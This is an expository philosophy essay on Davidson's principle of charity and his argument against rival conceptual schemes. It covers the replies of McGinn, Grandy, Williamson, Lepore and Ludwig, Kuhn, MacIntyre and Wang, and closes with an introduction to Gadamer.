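It is harder to show that both are mostly right. If an interpreter finds that Kurt agrees with her, his beliefs are true only if hers are. If hers are mostly false, charity will lead her to attribute the same false beliefs to him, and they will still agree. Davidson saw that he needed a further argument, and for some years he thought he had one.

### The omniscient interpreter

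Davidson published the argument in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* and repeated it in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). In the later paper he set out to show that "most of a person's beliefs must be true" (quoted in *Davidson and coherence*, 2012). Ward (1989) explains in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* that Davidson was arguing against the sceptic who says that our beliefs might be perfectly coherent and still be entirely false about the world.

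Imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world around Kurt, including what would cause him to accept any given sentence. She doesn't know what his sentences mean, so she interprets him as anybody else would, by assuming that he largely agrees with her. Since everything she believes is true, a speaker who largely agrees with her is largely right. If she applies the same method to Kurt's ordinary interpreter, she will find that this interpreter is largely right too. So Kurt and his ordinary interpreter cannot have been agreeing on a mass of falsehoods.

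Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton replied in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985). According to *Skeptical Hypotheses and 'Omniscient' Interpreters*, they read Davidson as relying on an unstated conditional about what an omniscient interpreter would find if there were one. But what would be true if such an interpreter existed may have no bearing on what is true without one. Suppose someone says of a dishonest firm that its accounts would be in order if it had an honest auditor. This may be true, because a firm willing to employ an honest auditor would have kept better accounts in the first place. The firm's actual accounts may still be in disorder.

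Anthony Brueckner answered that the omniscient interpreter need not exist in the same world as the speaker. On this reading, we ask what she would make of Kurt as he actually is, just as we might ask what an honest auditor would find in a company's actual books. That answers the complaint about theism, but Goldberg (2003) examines a related objection from critics, that the argument shows only that most of our beliefs are possibly true. If so, it is also possible that most of them are false, which is all the sceptic claims.

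A deeper problem is how the omniscient interpreter would attribute beliefs. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) defends Davidson against the charges that he assumed such a being exists and that his other views rule her out, but it traces the argument's apparent implausibility to his suggestion that she would attribute beliefs as a fallible human does. An interpreter who knew literally everything would already know what Kurt believes and would not need charity. If she knows everything except what he believes, she has to rely on charity, and her account of his beliefs will be only as good as charity is. It might be that Kurt is wrong about nearly everything and she misinterprets him. Davidson can exclude this only by showing that a correct interpretation always makes a speaker largely right about the world as it actually is, and if he can show that, he does not need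 the omniscient interpreter.

Davidson first published the argument in 1977 and retracted it in 1999. Glanzberg (2018), in *The Concept of Truth*, notes that Davidson also described his position at one point as a coherence theory of truth and later doubted the description.

After the retraction, Davidson still had another argument from the 1983 paper. He held that in the simplest cases we have to take a belief to be about whatever causes it. Kurt's belief that it is raining is about rain because rain regularly causes it. A lawn sprinkler can fool him now and then, but he cannot usually be wrong, because if something else regularly caused the belief, it would be about that other thing. The premises of this argument concern how beliefs get their content, not agreement between people. If it works, it gives Davidson a reason to think that our beliefs are mostly true, which the omniscient interpreter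 argument did not.

### A speaker who is wrong about everything

Colin McGinn tested this view in 1986 with the case of a brain in a vat, which Siantonas describes. A machine stimulates the brain exactly as the senses stimulate the brain of a twin living an ordinary life, and another device turns the first brain's activity into speech. From time to time the brain says "There is a round red thing before me". Nothing round and red is ever before it, but whenever it accepts this sentence, an electrode is sending a certain voltage into its occipital lobe, which processes vision. An interpreter who follows Davidson looks for the conditions in which the brain holds the sentence true, finds the electrode, and so has to interpret the sentence as a true remark about the electrode. On this reading, nearly all the brain's beliefs are true.

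McGinn finds this unbelievable. The brain and its twin are in exactly the same physical state, yet one is supposed to be thinking about voltages and the other about tomatoes. He accepts that what we think depends partly on our surroundings, but not that the state of the brain matters so little. On his method, the interpreter first uses what she knows of the brain's visual system to work out what experiences it is having, and then assumes that it trusts them. She would conclude that the brain believes there is a round red thing in front of it, and that it is wrong about this and about nearly everything else around it.

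A Davidsonian can ask how McGinn's interpreter knows which experience goes with which state of the visual system. Scientists learned this by studying ordinary people, who look at red things and report that they see red, and they could not have done so if these people had been wrong most of the time. So McGinn's method also depends on speakers who are largely right, but the interpreter can use what she has learned from them to understand one speaker who is not. Davidson's claim would then be about speakers in general and might fail for a particular one.

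Davidson can also accept some cases of widespread error without giving up his view of content. Suppose someone moved a brain into the vat last Tuesday, after forty years of normal life. Its words got their meaning from things like tomatoes and rain, so its remarks about the room around it are now false, but it is still right that rain is wet and that tomatoes grow on plants. A brain that has always been in the vat is the harder case. Even if Davidson is right that its beliefs are mostly true, the result is odd for anyone who hoped to derive truth from agreement. The brain and its twin are both mostly right and accept the same sentences, but they share almost no beliefs about their surroundings.

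McGinn concedes that we have to interpret people as trusting their experience, and that we could not interpret a creature that systematically distrusted its own. But he holds that such a creature is possible. Davidson has to deny this, and his denial rests on the premise that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker means.

### Counting beliefs

The claim that a speaker must be right about "most" things seems to require a way of counting beliefs. Neil Wilson, who introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, could count because he was dealing with a single name. He imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain construction in Latin grammar, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson took the name to refer to whoever makes the most of these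 statements true. This is Julius Caesar, not the British king Prasutagus, who was Boadicea's husband but does not fit the other four statements.

No definite proportion of a person's beliefs is true, because anyone can be credited with infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. If you think there are two cups on the table, you presumably also think there are fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. Suppose there are really three cups. You are wrong about the number, but all those other beliefs are true. You can also be credited with infinitely many false beliefs, such as that there are two cups and snow is white, or that there are two cups and Paris is in France.

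Davidson recognised the difficulty early. In *Radical Interpretation* he noted that an interpreter could not make the speaker right as often as possible, because there are infinitely many sentences. Siantonas points out that by the end of that paper Davidson had already moved from maximising agreement to optimising it. In 1984 he wrote that understanding needs "the right sort of agreement".

Optimising means giving some beliefs more weight than others. If Kurt stands in a downpour and denies that it is raining, the interpreter should suspect her translation. If he says the full moon gives people colds, she can translate him at face value and disagree. His mistake about the moon is easy to explain and does not stop her from knowing what he is talking about, whereas a mistake about the downpour would.

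This answers the objection, but it also changes the thesis. "Largely right" now means that the speaker is right about the things an interpreter needs in order to tell what his other beliefs are about, rather than about most things. Those may be a small part of his beliefs, and he and the interpreter could disagree about religion, medicine, politics and the origin of the world.

### Being right and being intelligible

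Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that an interpreter should not simply try to make a speaker's beliefs come out true. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he is looking at has a martini but is not a philosopher, while a philosopher is drinking a martini out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul right would decide that he was talking about the man in the garden. But Paul was plainly talking about the man in front of him, and he was wrong.

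Grandy replaced charity with a principle of humanity, on which we interpret others by supposing that their beliefs and desires are related in the way ours are. We can therefore attribute to a speaker the mistaken belief that a stranger is a philosopher, since we could easily make that mistake ourselves, but not an opinion about someone the speaker has never seen or heard of. Grandy also thought that we translate people in order to predict what they will do. Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride and thinks that he will look clumsy. We expect him to dance anyway. If we instead translate him as wanting to dance with an abacus, and as thinking that this will halve the number of shots Leeds United have on goal, we cannot predict what he will do, so the translation is useless.

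Grandy differs from Davidson less than he seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's interpreter as putting herself in the speaker's position and asking what she would believe there, which is nearly what Grandy recommends. Davidson's insistence on causes also gives the right answer about the party, because the man in front of Paul prompted the remark and the man in the garden did not. But Grandy's principle alone does not guarantee that anyone is largely right. If Paul had grown up among people who lied to him about everything beyond their village, we would attribute to him the many false beliefs we would have formed there ourselves. Davidson could accept this, since Paul would still be right about his own village, but Grandy's principle sets no limit in advance on Paul's errors, whose extent depends on his circumstances.

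Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that the best interpretation is the one that makes people know the most, rather than the one that makes the most of their beliefs true. This also handles the party example. Paul cannot know anything about the man in the garden, so taking the remark to be about that man would make it true without crediting Paul with any knowledge. Davidson's original view would count this accidentally true belief in the interpretation's favor, but Williamson's would not.

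On Williamson's principle, an interpreter should attribute as much knowledge to a speaker as possible. Since nobody can know what is false, a speaker who knows a great deal has many true beliefs. The principle therefore supports a conclusion close to Davidson's, but for a different reason. The conclusion is also weaker, because an interpreter might not be able to attribute much knowledge to a badly placed speaker. Siantonas prefers to interpret people as having the habits best suited to gaining knowledge. Consulting the timetable to find out about trains is a better habit than eavesdropping on the station staff, even if the timetable is occasionally wrong.

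### Whether the evidence is enough

These critics mostly accept that a radical interpreter can succeed and argue about which principle she should use. Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, in their book on Davidson of 2005, doubt that she can succeed at all. Restating the objection in reply to commentators, Ludwig separates two principles that might express the idea that language is public:

- Any speaker is interpretable in principle by any other speaker in any environment.
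- Any speaker is correctly interpretable by some speaker in some environment.

Davidson needs the stronger principle, that anyone can interpret anyone anywhere. If an interpreter who relied on charity could understand Kurt wherever Kurt was, then Kurt would have to be mostly right about his surroundings wherever he was. The weaker principle requires only that somebody could find out what Kurt means, perhaps his sister when he is at home. The public character of language seems to require no more than that, and Kurt could meet that requirement and still be wrong about nearly everything after someone has put his brain in a vat.

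Lepore and Ludwig also argue that the stronger principle is false. Whenever Kurt accepts "Es regnet", it is raining near him, drops of water are passing through the air above him, and clouds in the neighbourhood are losing water. The interpreter can base a T-sentence on any of these conditions, and each gives the German sentence a different meaning. In practice she will choose the rain, because people notice and talk about rain. But this is a fact about human psychology, and Ludwig points out that the radical interpreter has to justify everything from Kurt's behaviour and may not assume that his mind works like hers.

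Davidson's general answer to rival interpretations was to compare them with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Ludwig replies that this works for temperature because numbers have more structure than the temperatures they represent. Likewise, two interpretations could represent the same facts about Kurt only if the interpreter's language drew distinctions that his did not. But radical interpretation is supposed to work for every speaker, including one whose language is as rich as the interpreter's. If she interprets her next-door neighbour, she cannot say that the difference between rain and drops in the air exists only in her language.

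The objection has most force at the start of interpretation. Later, Kurt's other sentences will help, as "Es nieselt" did when he said it in a drizzle. If he has one sentence for rain and another for drops in the air, he will accept the second and reject the first when he walks past a fountain. Lepore and Ludwig therefore have to show that some rival theories would survive all the evidence, and Ludwig makes the conclusion conditional on this. Davidson's later idea of triangulation, in which two creatures react to each other and to the same object, also helps somewhat. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, regards it as a development of charity. Triangulation gives the interpreter a reason to take Kurt's words to be about things they both respond to, rather than events in his eyes or brain. It does not help her choose between rain and falling drops, since she and Kurt respond to both.

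Ludwig suggests that an interpreter could succeed if she also assumed that speakers are like us in certain psychological respects. He thinks Davidson's work on the structure of language would survive this change, but not the claim that radical interpretation, with no such assumption, shows what all speakers must be like.

### What lies beneath shared belief

Some recent work on charity also looks for what interpreter and speaker share besides their beliefs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Principle of Charity in Language* (Sultanescu, Abreu and Belleri 2025) presents an issue of the journal *Topoi* devoted to the principle. The issue includes a comparison of Davidson with the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who is not usually discussed alongside him.

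Cavell asked how we learn to use words in new situations. A child who has learned the word "mouth" from faces soon understands talk of the mouth of a cave. No rule tells the child that this use is allowed but that calling a window a mouth is odd. In *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969), Cavell explained that we can do this because we share "routes of interest and feeling, modes of response, senses of humour". He was drawing on Wittgenstein, who wrote that people who share a language agree in their form of life and not in their opinions.

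Davidson came close to this in the 1990s. He wrote that before there can be language, people must already generalise in similar ways that nobody has taught them. If a child hears "dog" several times in the presence of dogs, the lesson works only if the child finds those animals alike in the way that the teacher does. On this account, charity is unavoidable because the interpreter must start from her own sense of what is striking and what resembles what, and hope that Kurt's is similar.

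This explains what two strangers share before they meet better than the argument about disagreement did. They share ways of reacting that are not yet beliefs, so they can still disagree about almost anything. The shared reactions also provide the similarity between minds that Ludwig thinks the interpreter has to assume.

It does not establish that people are mostly right, however, because shared reactions can mislead everyone at once. The Müller-Lyer figure has two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, and most people see one line as longer. We understand a person who says so because we see it too, though we are all wrong. People discovered the error by measuring the lines, and they could agree on the result only because they react alike to the marks on a ruler.

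## Does Davidson show that there cannot be rival conceptual schemes?

Davidson's account of interpretation covers only speakers whom somebody can interpret. A relativist can accept it and still suppose that there are other speakers whose words nobody could translate into ours, and for whom different things are real. Davidson tried to rule this out in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

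Davidson was answering the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Whorf held that Hopi, a language of the American Southwest, contains a metaphysics so unlike ours that nobody can "calibrate" it with English. Kuhn wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution "live in different worlds". He and Feyerabend called the theories on either side *incommensurable*, a mathematical term for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

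Davidson remarks that Whorf uses English to tell us what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn describes the old science in modern terms. *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (Kindi 2017) reports that Putnam, more harshly, thought it "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. This is a fair objection, but a relativist could reply that the interesting schemes are the ones nobody has managed to describe. So Davidson has to show that the idea of such a scheme makes no sense.

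### Schemes as languages

When philosophers imagine other possible worlds, they usually keep their concepts fixed. We can describe a Bavaria where it never rains by using "rain" in its usual sense and counting different sentences as true. Kuhn, by contrast, imagined people describing one world with different concepts. Davidson asks how we could tell that their concepts were different.

Davidson proposes to study conceptual schemes by looking at languages. He holds that languages which can be translated into one another express the same scheme, so he treats a scheme as a set of such languages. If schemes were separate from languages, we would have to imagine a mind that sorts things in its own way while using a language that sorts them differently. Nor can anyone compare schemes by temporarily setting aside their own, since a person who lost all language would also lose the ability to think.

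Two people then have different schemes if translation between their languages fails. It fails completely if no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partially if only some can.

One quick argument against complete failure of translation is that any evidence that we could not interpret some noises would also be evidence that they were not speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true, but that merely asserting it would make "translates into English" part of the definition of a language. He also rejects a quick argument on the other side, that Saturnian might translate into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, while Plutonian does not translate into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. The speaker may tell us so, but if what he then reports makes no sense to us, we should begin to wonder whether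 we have understood Saturnian.

### The third dogma of empiricism

The relativist needs some other reason to call the untranslatable noises a language. Davidson thinks the usual reason comes from a picture he traces to Quine, among others.

In 1951 Quine attacked two "dogmas" of empiricism, the view that our knowledge of the world comes from experience. One was that sentences divide sharply into *analytic* ones, which are true by their meaning alone, such as "No bachelor is married", and *synthetic* ones, whose truth also depends on the world. The other was that each sentence has its own set of experiences that would confirm it. Quine proposed instead that our beliefs face experience together. Davidson agreed with the criticism, but noticed that Quine still separated a whole language or theory from uninterpreted experience. He called this dualism of scheme and content the third dogma of empiricism.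 He thought it might also be the last, because he could not see what would be distinctive about empiricism without it.

The dualism of scheme and content gives the relativist a way to distinguish an untranslatable language from mere noise. Suppose you hear sounds from the next valley that you can't interpret. They could be speech or the wind. The relativist says they are speech if the people there sort the same raw experience as we do, but in their own way. This experience must be common to both schemes, or they would not be rival ways of dealing with the same thing. But it must also lie outside both, because if each people could talk about it, they would have a shared subject and we could begin to translate.

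Giving up the analytic-synthetic distinction can also seem enough to produce rival schemes. If no sharp line separates what words mean from what people believe, a large enough change in belief changes the meanings, and a scientific revolution leaves people speaking a new language. Davidson replies by imagining himself as Minister of Scientific Language. He orders a citizen to stop talking about emotions and thoughts, and to talk instead about the bodily states that are more or less identical with them. The citizen adopts the new phrases, but for all the Minister knows, he uses them exactly as he used "angry" and "sad". Keeping the old words would not prove that he had kept the old concepts either. Davidson therefore suggests that Kuhn's scientists may be "only words apart".

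### Organising and fitting

Davidson sorts metaphors for conceptual schemes into two groups, according to whether the scheme is said to *organise* or to *fit* the world or experience.

To organise a closet, you arrange the things in it. If somebody told you to leave the shoes and shirts alone and organise the closet itself, you would not know what to do. Likewise, a language can sort the world only if there are things in the world to sort, and we have to be able to identify those things before we can say that other people sort them differently. Russian has one everyday word for light blue and another for dark blue, and no single word that covers both. We can say this in English because we and the Russians are talking about the same skies and cars. Davidson accepts gaps of this kind, and even allows that a word may have no equivalent in another language, so long as most of the rest of the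 language translates. But he denies that the image of organising helps us to conceive of a language none of which we could translate.

The relativist might object that organising does not always require items that are already separate. A surveyor can divide an empty plain into counties. But to know that two surveyors have divided the *same* plain differently, we still need a common system of coordinates, a way of locating places on the plain that does not depend on either map.

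Saying that languages organise experience does not help make sense of rival conceptual schemes. Experience consists of events such as losing a button, feeling warm or hearing an oboe, and a language that picks these out is already very like ours. And a language that organised only sensations would leave out knives, forks and railways.

The other image, fitting, applies to whole sentences and theories. A theory fits experience if the evidence bears it out. A theory can fit all the evidence we happen to have and still be false, so the relativist must mean that a scheme fits all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson argues that such a theory is simply true, and that talk of "fitting" adds nothing. If you say "My skin is warm", you speak truly if your skin is warm and falsely if it is not. We do not need to mention a further thing, called experience or reality, that the sentence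 fits.

Philosophers who believe that a theory could fit every possible observation and still be false will reject this step. A relativist would gain little by siding with them, since he wants to say that what people believe within another scheme is *true* for them, and a theory that merely fits their evidence might be false. So Davidson concludes that a scheme different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

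### Truth and translation

The question is now whether we can make sense of a language that is largely true but that we could never translate. Davidson's answer relies on Convention T, Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory passes if its theorems include, for each sentence of the language, a T-sentence with a translation of that sentence on the right-hand side. When the language is English, the right-hand side just repeats the sentence, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

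Such theorems look trivial, but together they determine which sentences of the language are true. Tarski's test does not define truth for all languages at once, but Davidson thinks it captures our best intuition about how we use the concept, and it relies on translation into a language we know. He concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation "at all". If he is right, we cannot conceive of a scheme that is "largely true but not translatable".

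The argument is weakest where it moves from Convention T to the claim that we cannot even think of a true sentence that has no English translation. Convention T sets out what a theory of truth in English must do. The theorems of such a theory have to contain English translations because they are themselves English sentences, and the claim does not follow from this. In *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson also takes truth for granted to explain how an interpreter finds out what a speaker's sentences mean. He could hardly do that if we had no grasp of truth apart from translation.

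Davidson could answer that the interpreter understands truth for her own sentences, and extends that understanding to Kurt's only as she interprets them. That would make the two papers consistent but weaken the conclusion. We could not say, sentence by sentence, when the sentences of an untranslatable language were true, but whether the language had any true sentences would remain an open question.

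### When only some of a language fails to translate

Partial failure of translation looks more promising for the relativist, because the part we can translate might help us see how the rest differs. To see this, the interpreter would have to know whether a disagreement comes from different concepts or different beliefs.

Suppose some islanders apply one word to herring, cod and whales, and we translate it as "fish". They then reject the sentence we translate as "Whales are not fish". We can say they have a false belief about whales, or we can decide that their word means any creature that swims in the sea, in which case they are right. Charity requires us to find them largely right, but it allows either treatment of this sentence. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to say the difference lies in their concepts rather than in their beliefs. We can make either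 kind of difference clearer by finding more sentences on which we and the islanders agree.

A distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred. There are hills and mountains, although nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. If the islanders also tell us that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and that they class whales with fish only because both live in water, it would be perverse to insist that they are wrong about whales. Davidson's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that people never differ in their concepts. It shows, as he also says, that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were *radically* different from ours.

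### Neither many schemes nor one

Davidson says it would be "equally wrong" to conclude that all human beings share a single conceptual scheme. If we cannot say what it would be for two people to have different schemes, the claim that everybody has the same one is empty. Similarly, if somebody tells you that everyone in your street has the same aura, but cannot say how two people's auras could differ, you have learned nothing about your neighbours. Davidson holds that any two speakers who understand each other agree about a great deal, but he does not list any beliefs or concepts that all speakers must have. He is not defending a universal framework like Kant's, in which a fixed set of categories shapes all human experience.

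P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who had tried to describe the basic structure of human thought, reviewed Davidson's essays in *Hot Pursuit*, in the London Review of Books. He wrote that Davidson "surely goes too far" in rejecting the very idea of a scheme, whatever we think of the case against radically different schemes. He also found Davidson inconsistent, because Davidson himself speaks of the most general aspects of language and reality. If a conceptual scheme is just the most general part of what people think, for example that there are lasting objects and other persons, then Strawson seems to be right, and we can harmlessly say that we have one. Davidson objects to a scheme in a more particular sense, a system that imposes order on something that had none.

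Davidson says that we do not give up the world when we give up such systems. We regain "unmediated touch with the familiar objects" that make our opinions true or false. If a scheme stood between Kurt and the rain, Kurt could always wonder whether it distorted what was there, and a relativist could say that rain existed only relative to Kurt's scheme. Without a scheme between them, Kurt's belief is about the rain, and it is true or false depending on whether it is raining.

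Richard Rorty suspected a trick here. According to *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (Wang, 2009), he noticed that Davidson seems to replace the notion of the world with that of the vast majority of our beliefs which nobody questions. If most of our beliefs must be true, most of the things they are about must exist, so we recover the familiar world from our beliefs. But Davidson did not think that tables and rain consist of beliefs. He held that our beliefs are about them because they cause those beliefs. His attack on conceptual schemes therefore does not establish by itself that we are in unmediated touch with the world. That claim also depends on his account of how beliefs get their content. John McDowell, who also rejects the dualism of scheme and content, uses Davidson's attack to deny that each tradition has its own world.

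### Speakers who are beyond us

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be truths that humans cannot conceive. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk about everyday things but could never understand the theory of relativity. One of their philosophers might argue that it is senseless to speak of truths that they could not express, and he would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think that we are better placed, and there may be beings who understand truths that we never could.

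Davidson could reply that we recognise the nine-year-olds' language because we can translate it, and that they recognise ours because they understand a good part of it, such as the part about dogs. Recognising a language does seem to depend on something like this. Archaeologists found clay tablets in Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and Greece, around 1900, and recognised the marks as writing half a century before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. The tablets had columns, numerals and pictures of goods, so they looked like accounts. In taking them for accounts, the archaeologists were already assuming that the people who wrote them counted sheep and jars as we do. The language of the tablets could also be translated, though nobody had yet done so.

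But this reply does not answer Nagel's case, because we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, while they cannot translate everything we say. Davidson sets such cases aside in a parenthesis, saying he will "neglect possible asymmetries". His argument gives us no reason to deny that some language might contain all of ours and much that we could not understand. If we met its speakers, we could talk with them about rocks and weather. Their successes, and our failure to follow their explanations, could lead us to conclude that they knew more than we did.

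But this possibility does not help the relativist. Relativity theory is true of the planet where the nine-year-olds live, whether or not they can understand it. Nagel was defending the view that reality may extend beyond our concepts, and on that view reality does not change when our concepts do.

### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn eventually answered Davidson that an interpreter may understand a foreign language without being able to translate it. According to Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, Kuhn's original 1962 notion of incommensurability covered differences in scientific standards, observation and concepts. He later confined it to meaning, and finally to small groups of terms defined by means of one another. In 1970, as Kindi describes, he still hoped that scientists from rival schools could overcome a breakdown in communication by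 becoming translators. He later came to think that he and Quine had both misdescribed the linguist in the jungle, who in his view learns the foreign language as a child would instead of translating it.

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn agrees that a person with enough imagination and patience can understand anything said in another language. But he uses "translation" to mean a nearly mechanical procedure, in which a manual specifies, for each context, which words of one language can replace which words of the other without changing the truth of what is said. In his address *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he says that learning produces "bilinguals, not translators". A person can become fluent in a language for which no such manual exists.

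One of Kuhn's examples there is "The cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, among them *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and whenever the English sentence is true, some French sentence describes the same event. But no French sentence is true in exactly the same cases as the English one. Another example is "planet". Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, whereas Copernicus counted the Earth as a planet but not the Sun. Kuhn argues that we cannot simply add Ptolemy's word to our vocabulary, because two kinds named in the same vocabulary may overlap only if one includes the other. A historian who uses both words must always keep track of which sense she is using.

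The chemistry of phlogiston is a harder case. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that burning bodies released it and that metals contained it. They called it a *principle*, by which they meant an ingredient that gives a body its characteristic properties. When they roasted a metal, it lost its phlogiston and crumbled into a powder called calx. When they heated the calx with charcoal, which was rich in phlogiston, it became a metal again. In 1774 Joseph Priestley obtained a gas in which candles burned brilliantly, and reasoned that it could absorb so much phlogiston because it contained so little. He called it "dephlogisticated air", and we call it oxygen. Suppose we try to replace the sentences of this theory with modern ones:

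| What the phlogiston chemist says | Nearest modern sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candles burn brilliantly in dephlogisticated air. | Candles burn brilliantly in oxygen. | Both sentences are about the same gas, and both are true. |
| The candle in the jar went out because the air was full of phlogiston. | The candle in the jar went out because it had used up too much of the oxygen. | The old explanation is that something entered the air, and the new one is that something left it. |
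| Metals resemble one another because they all contain the same principle. | None | Modern chemistry has no ingredient that makes metals metallic. |

The psychologist Susan Carey used this case to defend Kuhn, and Edward sets out her argument in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*. Carey considers two ways of presenting an old text that uses "principle". If we keep the word and explain it in a note, she says, we are teaching the reader some of the old language. If we use different modern words in different places, the result will be too disjointed to count as a translation. Edward objects that no single notion of translation supports both complaints. If a translation only has to express the same propositions, a disjointed text may succeed. If its purpose is to let rival scientists understand each other and argue, teaching them each other's words achieves that.

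Edward's objection is good, and Kuhn's definition strengthens it. Kuhn's manual may give different equivalents for a word in different contexts, so a translation may use two words for "principle". But Kuhn requires the replacement to keep the truth or falsity of the original. In the first row of the table it does. In the second we replaced a false explanation with a true one, and in the third no replacement is available.

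Davidson's interpreter can add the words "phlogiston" and "principle" to her English, explain them as above, and report that the chemist believed that metals contain phlogiston. The dispute therefore depends on whether an interpreter may enlarge her own language as she goes. If she may, she can translate any language she can learn, and Davidson holds that we could learn any language, given the time. Kuhn accepts that. Otherwise, Kuhn is right that some sentences do not translate, but Davidson had already allowed for such local failures. Even Quine, whom Davidson was criticising, took this line. Wang quotes him as saying that, for "a very alien conceptual scheme", he would have been content to speak of a language "awkward or baffling to translate".

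Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, made a similar point about traditions. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that a person can learn a foreign language as a "second first language", by living among its speakers much as a child does. That person can then see that some things in one language have no equivalent in the other. One of his examples is a town in the north of Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, means St Columba's oak grove, and people who used it placed the town in a history that began with the saint. The name Londonderry refers to the London merchants who paid for an English settlement there a thousand years later. Both names mark the same place on a map, but an Irish speaker of the time could not have used the English one without seeming to accept the settlers' claim.

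Davidson's argument raises the question of how anybody could know that a sentence was untranslatable without first translating it. MacIntyre's bilingual can know this because she understands each language directly, not by way of the other. She also doesn't have to shed her own scheme to compare it with another, which Davidson rightly thought impossible. But she is also good evidence for Davidson's main claim, because if one person can learn both languages, neither is closed to the speakers of the other. Kuhn says that two vocabularies must "overlap in major ways" or nobody brought up with one could acquire the other.

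### Differences that are not disagreements

Other critics accept Davidson's reasoning about translation but think he starts from the wrong idea of a scheme. If a scheme is a language whose sentences are largely true, two schemes can conflict only by counting different sentences as true. These critics reply that concepts are neither true nor false, so people can have different concepts without disagreeing about what is true. A Russian speaker has two words for blue, for example, but does not disagree with an English speaker about the colour of any car. P. M. S. Hacker, a scholar of Wittgenstein, made this kind of criticism in 1996.

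Wang goes further, arguing that rival schemes differ because each contains sentences that are neither true nor false from the standpoint of the other. A traditional Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. In Wang's account, a Western physician cannot tell what would count for or against this claim, so she cannot judge it true or false. Kuhn came to a similar view, that we must first ask whether a scientific statement is a candidate for truth or falsity, which depends on our vocabulary, and only then whether the evidence supports it.

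If Wang is right, "largely true but not translatable" is a poor description of a foreign scheme, and Davidson's case against that description does not settle whether there can be rival schemes. But Wang's example is not decisive. Many Western physicians would say that the statement about yin is false, because nothing in the body corresponds to the word. Whether or not they called it false, they could recognise it as a medical claim only because they agree with the Chinese physician that the patient has a spleen and is in pain. Wang grants this. He holds that all human beings share certain basic concepts, such as lasting objects, space and time, and that these produce an everyday experience on which different cultures build different theories.

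Wang also uses this everyday experience to answer the charge about the third dogma. Davidson assumed that the content of a scheme must be raw and neutral. Wang replies that the content can be the ordinary world of flowers, tables and other people, which already involves concepts but is common to everyone. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a river that gradually shifts the bed guiding it, to explain how we can distinguish a scheme from the beliefs it shapes without drawing a sharp line between them.

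Wang has described a coherent kind of scheme that Davidson's arguments do not rule out, but it is much more modest than the schemes that Whorf and the early Kuhn seemed to be describing. If the flower on the table is the same flower for everyone, cultures differ only in their theories of it. Nevo (2004), in *In defence of a Dogma*, makes the related objection that Davidson cannot move from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes", and that his own work supplies counterexamples. His view of the mind is a plausible one. English speakers can describe the same event as a decision or as a change in the brain, and Davidson held that no strict laws connect the two vocabularies. These could be called two schemes, although every English speaker has both.

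### What remains of relativism

Davidson's argument is strongest against the exciting form of conceptual relativism, on which each people imposes its own order on the same formless material. The relativist has to explain what this material is and why a scheme that nobody else could understand should count as a scheme, and Davidson shows that the usual explanations fail. His points about organising and fitting are enough to show this without Convention T, when combined with the fact that Kuhn and MacIntyre, who knew the best examples of untranslatable speech, also insisted that outsiders can learn it.

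Davidson allows that cultures can differ in their concepts, sometimes so much that an outsider has to live with people for years to understand them. Charles Taylor thinks these differences are reason enough to keep speaking of conceptual schemes.

The argument also has little force against relativists who do not rely on failures of translation. Evans-Pritchard explained Azande beliefs about witchcraft in English, and his readers understood them. A relativist who says that those beliefs are true for the Azande and false for us is not claiming that anything is untranslatable. Davidson's theory does not support this relativist, because its T-sentences state when a sentence is true without specifying for whom it is true. But a theory that does without relative truth does not refute it, and the relativist's main difficulty is still Siegel's question of what "true for the Azande" means.

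A relativist about justification is in a stronger position. He can accept that the Azande and their visitors are talking about the same illnesses and deaths and agree on most of the facts, and still hold that each side has its own standards for what counts as a good reason.

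## How does understanding work for Gadamer?

People learn what counts as a good reason from others, in a particular place and time. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer (1975) explains how someone who starts from inherited opinions can understand someone who started from different ones. His typical reader knows the language fairly well and already has views about the subject of the text, whereas Davidson's interpreter meets a stranger whose language she does not know.

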